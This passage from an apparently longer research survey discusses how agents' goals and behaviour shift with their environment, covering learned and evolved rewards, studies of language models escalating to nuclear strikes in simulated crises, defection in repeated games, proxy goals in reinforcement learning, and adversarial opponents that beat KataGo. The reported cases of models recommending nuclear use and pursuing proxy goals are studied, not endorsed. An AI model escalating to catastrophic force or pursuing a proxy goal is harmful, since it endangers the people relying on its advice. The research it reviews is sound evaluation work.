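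Later methods built on this idea. *oIRL* (2020) reports that rewards learned from demonstrations are generally too entangled with the dynamics to carry over to changed environments, and that adversarial methods have had some success in reducing the problem. *f-IRL* (2020) proves that a reward function disentangled from all possible dynamics must depend on the situation alone. Its method recovers such a reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

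A reward function that depends only on the forager's position can't express a penalty for firing a beam, even if the true reward includes one. This restriction also doesn't help an observer who started with the wrong map. In the detour example, the inferred reward depended only on whether the forager was in the camp, and it still had the wrong sign.

Developers often learn rewards from people's comparisons of behaviour instead of from demonstrations. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward functions learned this way that made very few errors on held-out comparisons. These functions still failed in situations unlike those in the training data, because they had learned to reward features that merely correlated with what people preferred. A low test error is therefore weak evidence of how well a learned reward will work once an agent trained on it reaches new situations.

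People who rate situations can also confuse reward with value, which is the future reward an agent can expect. A person might give a high score to standing beside a full apple tree because the agent can soon pick apples. If a designer uses this score as a reward, the agent can collect it at every step by standing there and never picking anything. The score also reflects the old environment, since an agent beside a full tree can expect far fewer apples once a rival has arrived.

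### Rewards chosen by search

A program can select reward functions by their results without anyone having a true reward in mind. Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest average fitness, and their experiments show how far this function can differ from fitness.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. In the best one, the agent lost 0.01 points for each step it was hungry, or 0.05 if it was also thirsty.

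The extra 0.04 for thirst made a considerable difference. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If the penalty was too high, the agent avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough. The agent needs this extra reward because its life is short and it learns slowly. Given unlimited time, it could learn on its own that drinking leads to eating.

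In the other experiment, the agent had to open boxes to find food. In one version, food was there throughout the agent's life, and in the second it appeared only after 10,000 steps. The best reward function for the second version rewarded opening boxes even when they were empty, so the agent practised early and could eat as soon as food appeared. An onlooker who saw the agent spend half its life opening empty boxes might well think it had the wrong goal.

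Neither experiment shows a sharp shift caused by the environment. The narrow range of useful thirst penalties shows only that fitness is sensitive to the reward function, and two versions of the box world are too few to show how the best reward changes between them.

A later experiment in the same framework varied the environment in small increments. An agent could eat worms on the spot, worth 0.04 points of fitness each, or carry a worm past barriers and use it to catch a fish, worth a full point. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn. The researchers varied the agent's lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000, and searched for the best reward function at each length.

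| Length of life | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 steps or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

When the agent's lifetime increases from 25,000 to 26,000 steps, or four per cent, the rewards for eating fish and worms swap signs, although the measure of fitness stays the same. The two strategies are nearly tied at this point, because an agent that learns to fish overtakes one that eats worms at about this age. An agent bred for the shorter life has a reward function that punishes it for eating fish, so it will avoid them however long it then lives, whereas an agent whose reward was its fitness could still learn to fish.

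The lifetime at which the best reward function stops favouring worms also depends on the agent. An agent that makes more random moves tends to eat the worm before reaching the fish, and the best reward function for it still favours worms at longer lifetimes.

DeepMind used selection of this kind on a much larger scale in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2019). A population of 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in teams. Each agent had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag, and an evolutionary process copied and altered the rewards of agents that won more often. The study shows that selection can find useful internal rewards in a competitive game. The maps varied from match to match, but the researchers did not change one feature of the game step by step and track the evolved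 rewards, so the study does not show whether those rewards would change gradually or suddenly with the rules.

### Preferences that rivals can see

Agents selected in competition are also influenced by their rivals, who may respond to what the agents appear to want. Economists began studying this long before learning agents of this kind existed. In their models, people act on their preferences, but selection depends on the material payoffs that result.

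Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, separate two effects of a bias, which is any difference between what a player tries to maximize and its actual payoff. Let $x$ be the player's own action, $y$ the rival's action, $\Pi(x,y)$ the player's actual payoff and $b$ the size of the bias. A slight increase in the bias changes the payoff by

$$\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{db} + \frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{db}.$$

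The first term is the direct effect, through the player's own action. It is zero for an unbiased player, who has already chosen the best $x$. The second term is the indirect effect, through the rival's response, and it usually isn't zero. A small bias therefore barely lowers the player's payoff directly, but can raise it noticeably if it changes the rival's action.

Suppose two foragers choose how much effort to put into gathering, and each unit of effort brings in $12 - x - y$ apples, where $x$ and $y$ are their efforts. Two unbiased foragers each choose an effort of 4 and get 16 apples. Now suppose one forager's reward function adds three points per unit of effort, so that it enjoys gathering for its own sake. If the rival knows this, it cuts its effort to 3, while the eager forager raises its own to 6 and gets 18 apples. If the rival doesn't know, it stays at 4, and the eager forager chooses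 5.5 and gets only 13.75 apples, fewer than if it had been unbiased.

What survives in the long run depends on how often foragers can see each other's reward functions. Let $q$ be the share of encounters in which both can, and suppose that in the rest they expect a typical opponent. In a population where everyone has a bonus of $b$ per unit of effort, a forager with a slightly higher bonus gains at a rate of $(12-5b)/9$ when rivals can see it and loses at a rate of $b/2$ when they can't. These balance when

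$$q\,\frac{12-5b}{9} = (1-q)\,\frac{b}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{24q}{9+q}.$$

| Share of encounters in which rivals see each other's rewards | Surviving bonus | Effort per forager | Apples per forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 4.09 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 4.42 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 4.80 | 11.5 |

The bonus rises smoothly with visibility. It also leaves everyone worse off, because each forager gains by intimidating the others but all end up gathering too much.

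The orchard is one case of a more general result. *What to maximize if you must* (2007), a companion paper, proves that in almost every game, and for almost every family of biases, some degree of bias benefits the player, so selection that favours higher payoffs will not remove the bias. The useful bias depends on the game, and may be altruism, spite or overconfidence instead of aggression.

Heifetz and colleagues need stronger assumptions to predict which preferences a population ends up with. Every pair of preferences must lead to exactly one equilibrium, and all possible degrees of bias must be present at the start. Repeatedly eliminating the biases that earn lower payoffs must also leave only one. The orchard meets these conditions, but the stag hunt doesn't, because it has several equilibria. Learning agents complicate the prediction because they may not have reached an equilibrium when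 selection takes place.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya ask which outcomes could resist invasion by a few newcomers with any other preferences. As Heifetz and colleagues summarize, a stable outcome must be efficient if players can observe each other's preferences, and must be an equilibrium if they can't. Pardo (2017) reports in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that they also found that an equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers its own action may stop being stable if a signal fully reveals the opponent's preferences, even very rarely.

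The stag hunt shows how this can happen. Suppose that everyone hunts hares and gets 1. A few newcomers also hunt hares, but when two of them recognize each other for certain, they hunt the stag together and get 4. They never do worse than the others and sometimes do better, so their numbers grow however rarely they recognize each other. If recognition is impossible, they have no advantage.

Pardo shows that the result depends on the signal being reliable. If the signal is almost uninformative, every such equilibrium is stable, no matter how often the signal appears. Suppose that newcomers make up one per cent of the hunters and that a signal is twice as likely to appear when a newcomer meets another newcomer as when it meets anyone else. After seeing the signal, a newcomer still has only about a two per cent chance of facing another newcomer. Hunting the stag then earns 0.08 on average, against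 1.04 for hunting a hare. By contrast, a signal that reveals a rival's preferences with certainty can change which preferences survive, even if it rarely appears.

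## How language models change course in simulated crises

A language model in a simulated crisis gets no further training, unlike agents trained on a learned reward function. The researcher changes only the text describing the situation, as in the scarcity tests of language models.

### A nuclear crisis in 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues had found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne's games last much longer, so each side can build a reputation and exploit it. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of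 itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assesses the situation and forecasts its opponent's next move. It then announces what it intends to do and chooses an action, which may differ from the one it announced. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The models see only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne gives each one a number. Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, a limited nuclear strike is 450, a nuclear threat against major cities is 850 and strategic nuclear war is 1,000.

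The rules reward escalation. The side that chooses the higher option gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. Any action at 125 or above has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which moves it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that has the accident learns that it was unintended.

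Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude games a model played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
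| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. In one game, a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

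Claude's results changed much more than its behaviour did. Its median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game, and three of its four losses under a deadline were to GPT-5.2. Claude probably lost more often mainly because GPT-5.2 had started to escalate.

Two of GPT-5.2's deadline games ended in strategic nuclear war by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one and 725 in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these as choices, but the main text and a shorter account, Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), make clear that they were accidents. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent attack. No model chose any of the eight options that concede something to the other side.

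### What changed along with the deadline

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were built into the scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the text. The open-ended games were about a test of alliance leadership or a rising power challenging a declining one. Three of the four deadline scenarios gave the models reasons to consider nuclear weapons. In one, the instructions say that survival requires "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent is ready. In another, they say that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. In the third, they tell one side that it is weaker in conventional forces and must rely on nuclear deterrence.

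The mineral race offers the fairest comparison because its text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 escalated further there (its highest actions were between 450 and 725) than in open-ended games (125 to 450), but not as far as in the other deadline scenarios (725 to 1,000), which do mention them. The mineral race also has higher stakes than an ordinary dispute, because the winner takes everything, so the time limit isn't the only difference even in this comparison.

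The models also knew about the 40-turn limit in the open-ended games. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one copy slowly lost territory for 40 turns, yet neither copy went above 125, so a known last turn is not always enough to make GPT-5.2 escalate. However, the losing copy finished only about half a point behind, and its instructions did not emphasize the time limit.

The samples are small. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins were spread at random over its 12 games, all six would fall in deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. The figure for Claude's six open-ended wins is also 3 per cent, but it isn't independent evidence, because the two models played half of those games against each other. GPT-5.2 also met Claude more often in open-ended games (three of four) than in deadline games (three of eight). This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended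 games against Claude and won all three deadline games.

### One aim with a new best plan

Even if the deadline caused the escalation, GPT-5.2 may have had the same aim throughout. Suppose a leader values victory at 1 point and counts any use of nuclear weapons as a loss of 0.6. It is behind, conventional fighting has a 10 per cent chance per turn of winning the game, and a nuclear strike would win for certain. Striking is then worth 0.4. If one more turn remains after this one, holding back is worth

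$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46,$$

because the leader can still strike next turn. With more turns left, holding back is worth even more. On the last turn, it is worth only 0.1. This leader therefore looks peaceful on every turn except the last, when it launches a nuclear strike, although its preferences never change.

Payne similarly suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. As evidence, he notes that GPT-5.2 never chose the top of the escalation ladder and limited its most extreme deliberate strike to military targets. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training caused the restraint. A rival interpretation is that talk of deadlines and annihilation brings out a different aim, such as winning at any cost.

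An experimenter could tell the two apart by running the game many times from the same midgame position, against an opponent with scripted moves, and changing one thing at a time. A model with one aim should escalate when it is behind and has few turns left, and urgent wording that leaves the rules unchanged should have little effect on it. A model that uses nuclear weapons only to avoid defeat should also stop using them if the experimenter guarantees it a conventional victory, as in the earlier test with the forager's apples.

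### Launching when already ahead

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) ran nearly this experiment. Two fictional nations compete for a resource over ten rounds. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model advises one nation in the tenth. That nation has armed its nuclear weapons, while its opponent has none and can't retaliate. Touchent varied only each side's share of the resource and the language of the prompt, and ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often the model launched in the English runs.

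| Model | Losing, 10% to 55% | Level, 30% each | Winning, 55% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus behaved as if it would launch only to avoid defeat. GPT-5.2 launched even when it was far ahead in the last round, so it didn't seem to treat nuclear weapons as a last resort. But the instructions gave it little reason to hold back. According to the instructions, which don't mention casualties, the nation's leaders expect to win and launching guarantees victory. With only three distributions of the resource, we can't tell whether Claude Opus switches abruptly to launching somewhere between even and losing or becomes gradually more willing to launch as its position worsens.

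Changing the language greatly affected some models, even though the rules and the position stayed the same. In the level scenario, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In the winning scenario, Gemini Pro's launch rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, to test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered. In the winning scenario with an English prompt, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Without an instruction, it launched in 40 per cent. Telling it to write its analysis in English, which it was already doing, therefore more than doubled the launch rate.

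Neither change affected what a launch would achieve, so these results are hard to explain as a new best plan for the same aim. Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims. Claude's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral downsides that were not in the prompt. Even in English, it launched in one of the 13 winning runs where its reasoning contained moral vocabulary, compared with 11 of the other 17. This doesn't show that the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

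### Added sentences and named countries

If alarming words alone explained GPT-5.2's escalation in Payne's deadline games, similar words should have a large effect in other scenarios. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight models, including GPT-5.2, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 responses. In each escalation scenario, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses among five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. In one version, they added a sentence describing the situation as a threat to the state's survival and another raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

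With these sentences, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 17.0 per cent of responses, up from 12.8 per cent without them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest increase, from 15.8 to 24.0 per cent, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. Such wording is therefore unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.2's escalation under Payne's deadlines. The comparison is loose, though, because the benchmark uses a single multiple-choice question, with no territory to lose and no last turn.

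Changing the country had a larger effect. The models' average rate was 31 per cent when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. For the Chinese model GLM-4.7, it was 55 per cent for North Korea and under 10 per cent for Israel. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling these differences bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines, which a good adviser might take into account. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Changing a country's name gives the model a lot of information about the situation, even though it changes little of the text.

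Models' answers to the benchmark also varied when the researchers asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's results should therefore be treated with caution, because each model played between four and eight games against other models in each type of game.

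GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies, with very different results. It launched in every English run of Touchent's test. In the benchmark, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation responses. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. No single one of these tests is enough to call GPT-5.2 aggressive or restrained in general.

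Earlier models varied widely too. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The project's online dashboard, CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force in about 17 per cent of two-option escalation questions and Llama 3.1 8B in about 45. The preprint, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), reports that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain, but in the nuclear benchmark the rate was lowest for the United States. The effect of naming a country in one set of questions and models therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in another.

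### Games with a known end

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers can change the time horizon and nothing else. Suppose that two cooperators get 3 points each per round, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. The game ends after each round with probability $w$, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards. Cooperating throughout is better than defecting throughout if

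$$\frac{3}{w} > 5 + \frac{1-w}{w}, \qquad \text{that is, if } w < 0.5.$$

A player who wants only points should therefore switch from cooperating to defecting when the chance of ending passes one half.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with these payoffs in which each match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, so matches lasted about ten, four or just over one round on average. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed against fixed strategies, and the more successful players had more copies in the next phase. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when other players exploited them. Differences between tournaments aren't due to the chance of ending alone, because the researchers ran each combination of model type and chance of ending only once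 and the mix of opponents changed during play.

The models often mentioned the horizon in their written reasoning, but didn't always draw the right conclusion from it. In one match with a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini gave that chance as a reason to defect for short-term points. Its opponent was copying Gemini's previous move, but forgiving one defection in ten. Against that strategy, Gemini would have scored more on average by cooperating for the rest of the match, although it couldn't identify that strategy with certainty.

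In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) varied little besides the deadline. They told models that a game would last either at least ten rounds or exactly ten. When told "at least ten", all five models cooperated in every round. When told "exactly ten", GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while the other four still cooperated throughout. Defecting in a known last round earns more points whatever the opponent does, and the scoring was the same in both versions, so a change of aim isn't needed to explain GPT-5's switch. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four that kept cooperating, also hardly changed its level of escalation under Payne's deadlines.

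Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs in 11 steps, from a game where cooperating requires no sacrifice to one where mutual defection yields as much as mutual cooperation. GPT-5 cooperated less as the sacrifice grew. Claude kept the same strategy until the last step, then switched to copying its opponent's previous move. Its strategy also didn't change when the chance of the game ending varied from 1 to 50 per cent. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since cooperating can still be the better choice over that range against an opponent who punishes defection.

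Adding one sentence to the instructions affected Claude much more than any of these changes. When the instructions included "Think about winning", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost all the time. They did much the same when told to maximize their own points, although the instructions already said that their final reward was their total points. An agent that calculates the best way to earn points should respond to the payoffs and the horizon and ignore a sentence that repeats its goal, but Claude did nearly the opposite. One explanation is that the models take such a sentence as a sign of how the user wants them to play, which would be reasonable for an assistant, even if not for a player of this game.

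Models sometimes respond to the structure of a game instead of its labels. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* covers over 200,000 decisions by seven models. It reports that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves.

### Objections to simulated crises

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, in which one model plays eight nations over 14 days. They used Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking the model to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before acting added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Lowering the temperature setting, so that the model chose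 its words less randomly, reduced the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

Their results show that a high escalation score can be an artefact of careless prompting. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A nation that escalates less may be managing the crisis well or just giving way, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's open-ended games. And if 50 words can more than halve escalation, other small changes to the prompt might raise it again.

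Leo Keay argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that abstract scenarios like Payne's offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. Keay supplies a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs it hundreds of times on concrete scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these runs, a side tends to use nuclear weapons when it is about to lose the conventional war, and their use usually stays limited. Keay doesn't report how often this happens, so we can't compare the results with Payne's, where 95 per cent of games saw nuclear use. Keay and Payne agree, however, that the prospect of defeat makes nuclear use more likely.

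Another objection is that the fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union, so the models may be imitating what they have read about the Cold War. Payne replies that the models switched sides between games and still differed from one another in the same ways. This shows that the descriptions of the states don't fully determine the models' behaviour, but the descriptions could still make all three models more likely to escalate. The scoring may do so too, since territory goes to whichever side escalates further. Rerunning the games with a rule that takes territory away from any side that uses nuclear weapons would show how much of the escalation comes from the scoring. Payne also expects newer models to replace these soon, and they may behave differently.

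## Testing for sensitivity and training against it

Touchent tested three ways of dividing a resource, and Shah and colleagues tested three episode lengths. Three settings are too few to distinguish a sudden change in behaviour from a gradual one. A better test would use more settings and more runs. The foragers are a convenient example because we can calculate what they should do.

### From one quantity to a full sweep

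Suppose the designer now subtracts eight points from a forager each time it disables its rival, and wants to know whether this penalty prevents attacks however scarce apples are. The designer should vary only the supply of apples per step, keeping the penalty fixed.

The designer then has to decide whether to retrain the foragers. Training new foragers at each level of supply, as Leibo and colleagues did, shows which behaviour the reward leads to at that level. Testing trained foragers in a new orchard shows what they learned in the old one and can reveal a proxy goal. The same kind of test shows how a trained language model responds to a new context. The designer can also vary the training orchards and keep the test orchard fixed, to find out which training orchards produce a proxy goal. If a program selected the reward function, the designer has to rerun that program in each environment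 and compare the reward functions it selects, because retraining on the old reward function would hide any change in the selection.

When two foragers learn together, one may start attacking only because the other did. Retraining one forager against a frozen copy of the other rules this out.

Each setting needs several runs that differ only in their random seed. The designer should also record behaviour, such as how often each forager attacks, because reward hardly changes near a tie between plans. The table shows what each plan earns over 30 steps, and the last column gives invented results for 20 training runs per setting.

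| Apples per step | Peace | Attack, after the penalty | Runs that end in attack, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 11.25 | 10.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 13.50 | 14.50 | 16 |
| 1.00 | 15.00 | 17.00 | 19 |
| 1.10 | 16.50 | 17.00 | 13 |
| 1.25 | 18.75 | 17.00 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 30.00 | 17.00 | 0 |

Attacking is the better plan at any supply between 0.8 and about 1.13. In poorer orchards, a lone forager gathers too little to make up for the penalty, and in richer ones, foragers earn more by staying peaceful. A designer who tested only supplies of 0.5, 1.25 and 2 would miss this range, see one attack in 60 runs, and probably conclude that the penalty works.

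Where possible, it is better to estimate where two plans tie and sample densely there than to use the common shortcut of sampling more only between settings where behaviour differs. The shortcut would fail here because the three coarse settings give almost the same result. Odd results, like the single attack at 1.25, also deserve a closer look.

### Distinguishing a wrong goal from lost skill

If a forager earns little reward in a new orchard, the designer can test it there without its rival. If it gathers well alone but chases the rival when they are together, it has kept its skill and is probably pursuing something other than apples. If it also gathers badly alone, the low reward may reflect only lost skill.

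Brown and Young built a similar check into their maze tests. For each pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. An agent that regularly reaches one of the two can still find its way. Reaching neither is harder to interpret, because the agent may be lost or may not be drawn to either object.

Proxy goals are sometimes hard to score, so in Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted the keys the agent was carrying. The distinguishing levels had only three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was competently collecting more keys than it could use.

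Some policies, like the decision tree in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, are simple enough to inspect before testing, but most agents in this field are neural networks, which nobody can read this way.

### Atari games made easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on altered versions of Atari games. They changed values in the game's memory during play, which let them alter one feature at a time. In Kangaroo, for example, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player, and in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, they stopped the cars.

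The agents had trained only on the original games. For comparison, people practised one of 15 original games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. The table shows typical scores before and after the change for three kinds of agent and people. DQN is the type of network Leibo and colleagues used in Gathering.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
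|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent pauses | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

In Pong, an agent can come to depend on its opponent's habits. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle. In a 2024 study, Delfosse and other colleagues found that agents play worse if the opponent is hidden. In the newer test, the opponent stays visible but stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent. This shouldn't matter to a player who watches the ball, but DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15.

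Maps showing which parts of the screen influenced PPO had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent appeared to use the right information. The input format also affected performance. Four versions of PPO that received simplified images of the objects still beat the pausing opponent, while a network that received a list of object positions lost by 20 points.

The Pong agents probably still had the right goal but relied on a cue that had stopped working. The Kangaroo result is less clear. Delfosse and colleagues note that Kangaroo agents prefer fighting enemies to rescuing the kangaroo's child, so an agent with that proxy goal would have nothing to do once the enemies were gone. But an agent confused by the emptier screen would also score zero. A record of where the kangaroo went would help to distinguish these two explanations.

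In most games, people started from much lower scores than the agents, which left them more room to improve. That can't explain the result in Kangaroo, where people scored far more than the agents in the altered version, but in Pong people still lost by 12 points. Not every altered version was easier. People scored 997 in the original Ms. Pac-Man and 674 in a version with a different maze.

The Space Invaders test comes closest to a sweep, because the researchers moved the shields by both one and three pixels. Moving them one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314 but hardly changed PPO's, and moving them three pixels cut DQN's to 475. A change that people may not notice can therefore greatly lower one agent's score and barely affect another's.

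### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

In a strategic environment, an unusual opponent can lead an agent into situations that its training never covered. Researchers search for such opponents by freezing the agent, so that it stops learning, and training a new agent only to beat it. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) shows that this works in contests between simulated robots, such as penalty shootouts. The frozen robots had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents.

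*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The resulting opponents didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97 per cent of games by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Adam Gleave told Scientific American that the researchers could beat these opponents fairly easily themselves.

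KataGo learned by self-play, which in theory converges to an equilibrium in games like Go. No opponent can reliably beat a player at such an equilibrium, but some have reliably beaten KataGo, so its training must have stopped well short of one.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, KataGo's training included added positions that showed the weakness. The second alternated several rounds of attack and defence, and the third used a different type of neural network. Training on known attacks protected well against those attacks. But newly trained opponents beat all three defended programs, mostly with variants of the same basic strategy, and needed far less computing power than the programs they beat.

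In the defence with repeated rounds, 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker. In the maze games, a share of 10 per cent was enough to prevent the wrong goal. The difference may be that the mazes varied only in where a few objects were, whereas this weakness in Go takes many more forms. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer similarly notes that the number of variants is combinatorially large.

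These defeats are failures of skill, since nothing suggests that KataGo stopped trying to win. They still matter for anyone testing an agent's goals, because an agent that behaves well against every familiar opponent may behave differently against one trained to exploit it.

### Looking for goals inside an agent

If researchers could find an agent's goal inside its network, they might need to test fewer situations. One researcher tried to find the goal of an agent with about five million parameters, trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-style game. The agent gathers resources, fights monsters and makes tools to complete a long list of achievements.

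The researcher first used simple predictors to predict the agent's current goal from the activity inside its network. They were accurate, but equally simple predictors that saw only the agent's input did about as well, so their accuracy was no evidence that the network stored a goal. Changing the network's activity in the directions that the first predictors had found didn't make the agent pursue anything else.

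Changing the network's weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, then put some of the changed weights into the original. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task.

This doesn't mean the agent has a small part where any goal can be entered. Each task needed its own set of weights, and the researcher thinks these weights strengthen reflexes, such as approaching nearby coal, rather than redirect any long-term planning. A different agent might store its aims differently. In 2023, Mini and colleagues altered a maze-solving agent's behaviour by changing one of its internal representations.

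If altering one weight in 10,000 can redirect an agent, as the experiment suggests, developers can't rely on the size of an update to predict how much it will change the agent's behaviour.

### Training on the situations of greatest regret

Designers can use an algorithm, called the adversary, to find situations where the agent does much worse than it could, so they don't have to try to list every important situation themselves. The adversary chooses training levels where this shortfall, called regret, is high, and the agent learns to reduce it.

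Let $G(\pi,\Lambda)$ be the average regret of policy $\pi$ over a mix of levels $\Lambda$. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest in the mix that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi,\Lambda).$$

If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be the best one in every level, so this minimum is zero. Real training might find a policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ above zero. That policy's regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ in every mix, including the one it meets in use. Its average return there, $V$, therefore satisfies

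$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}}) - \varepsilon.$$

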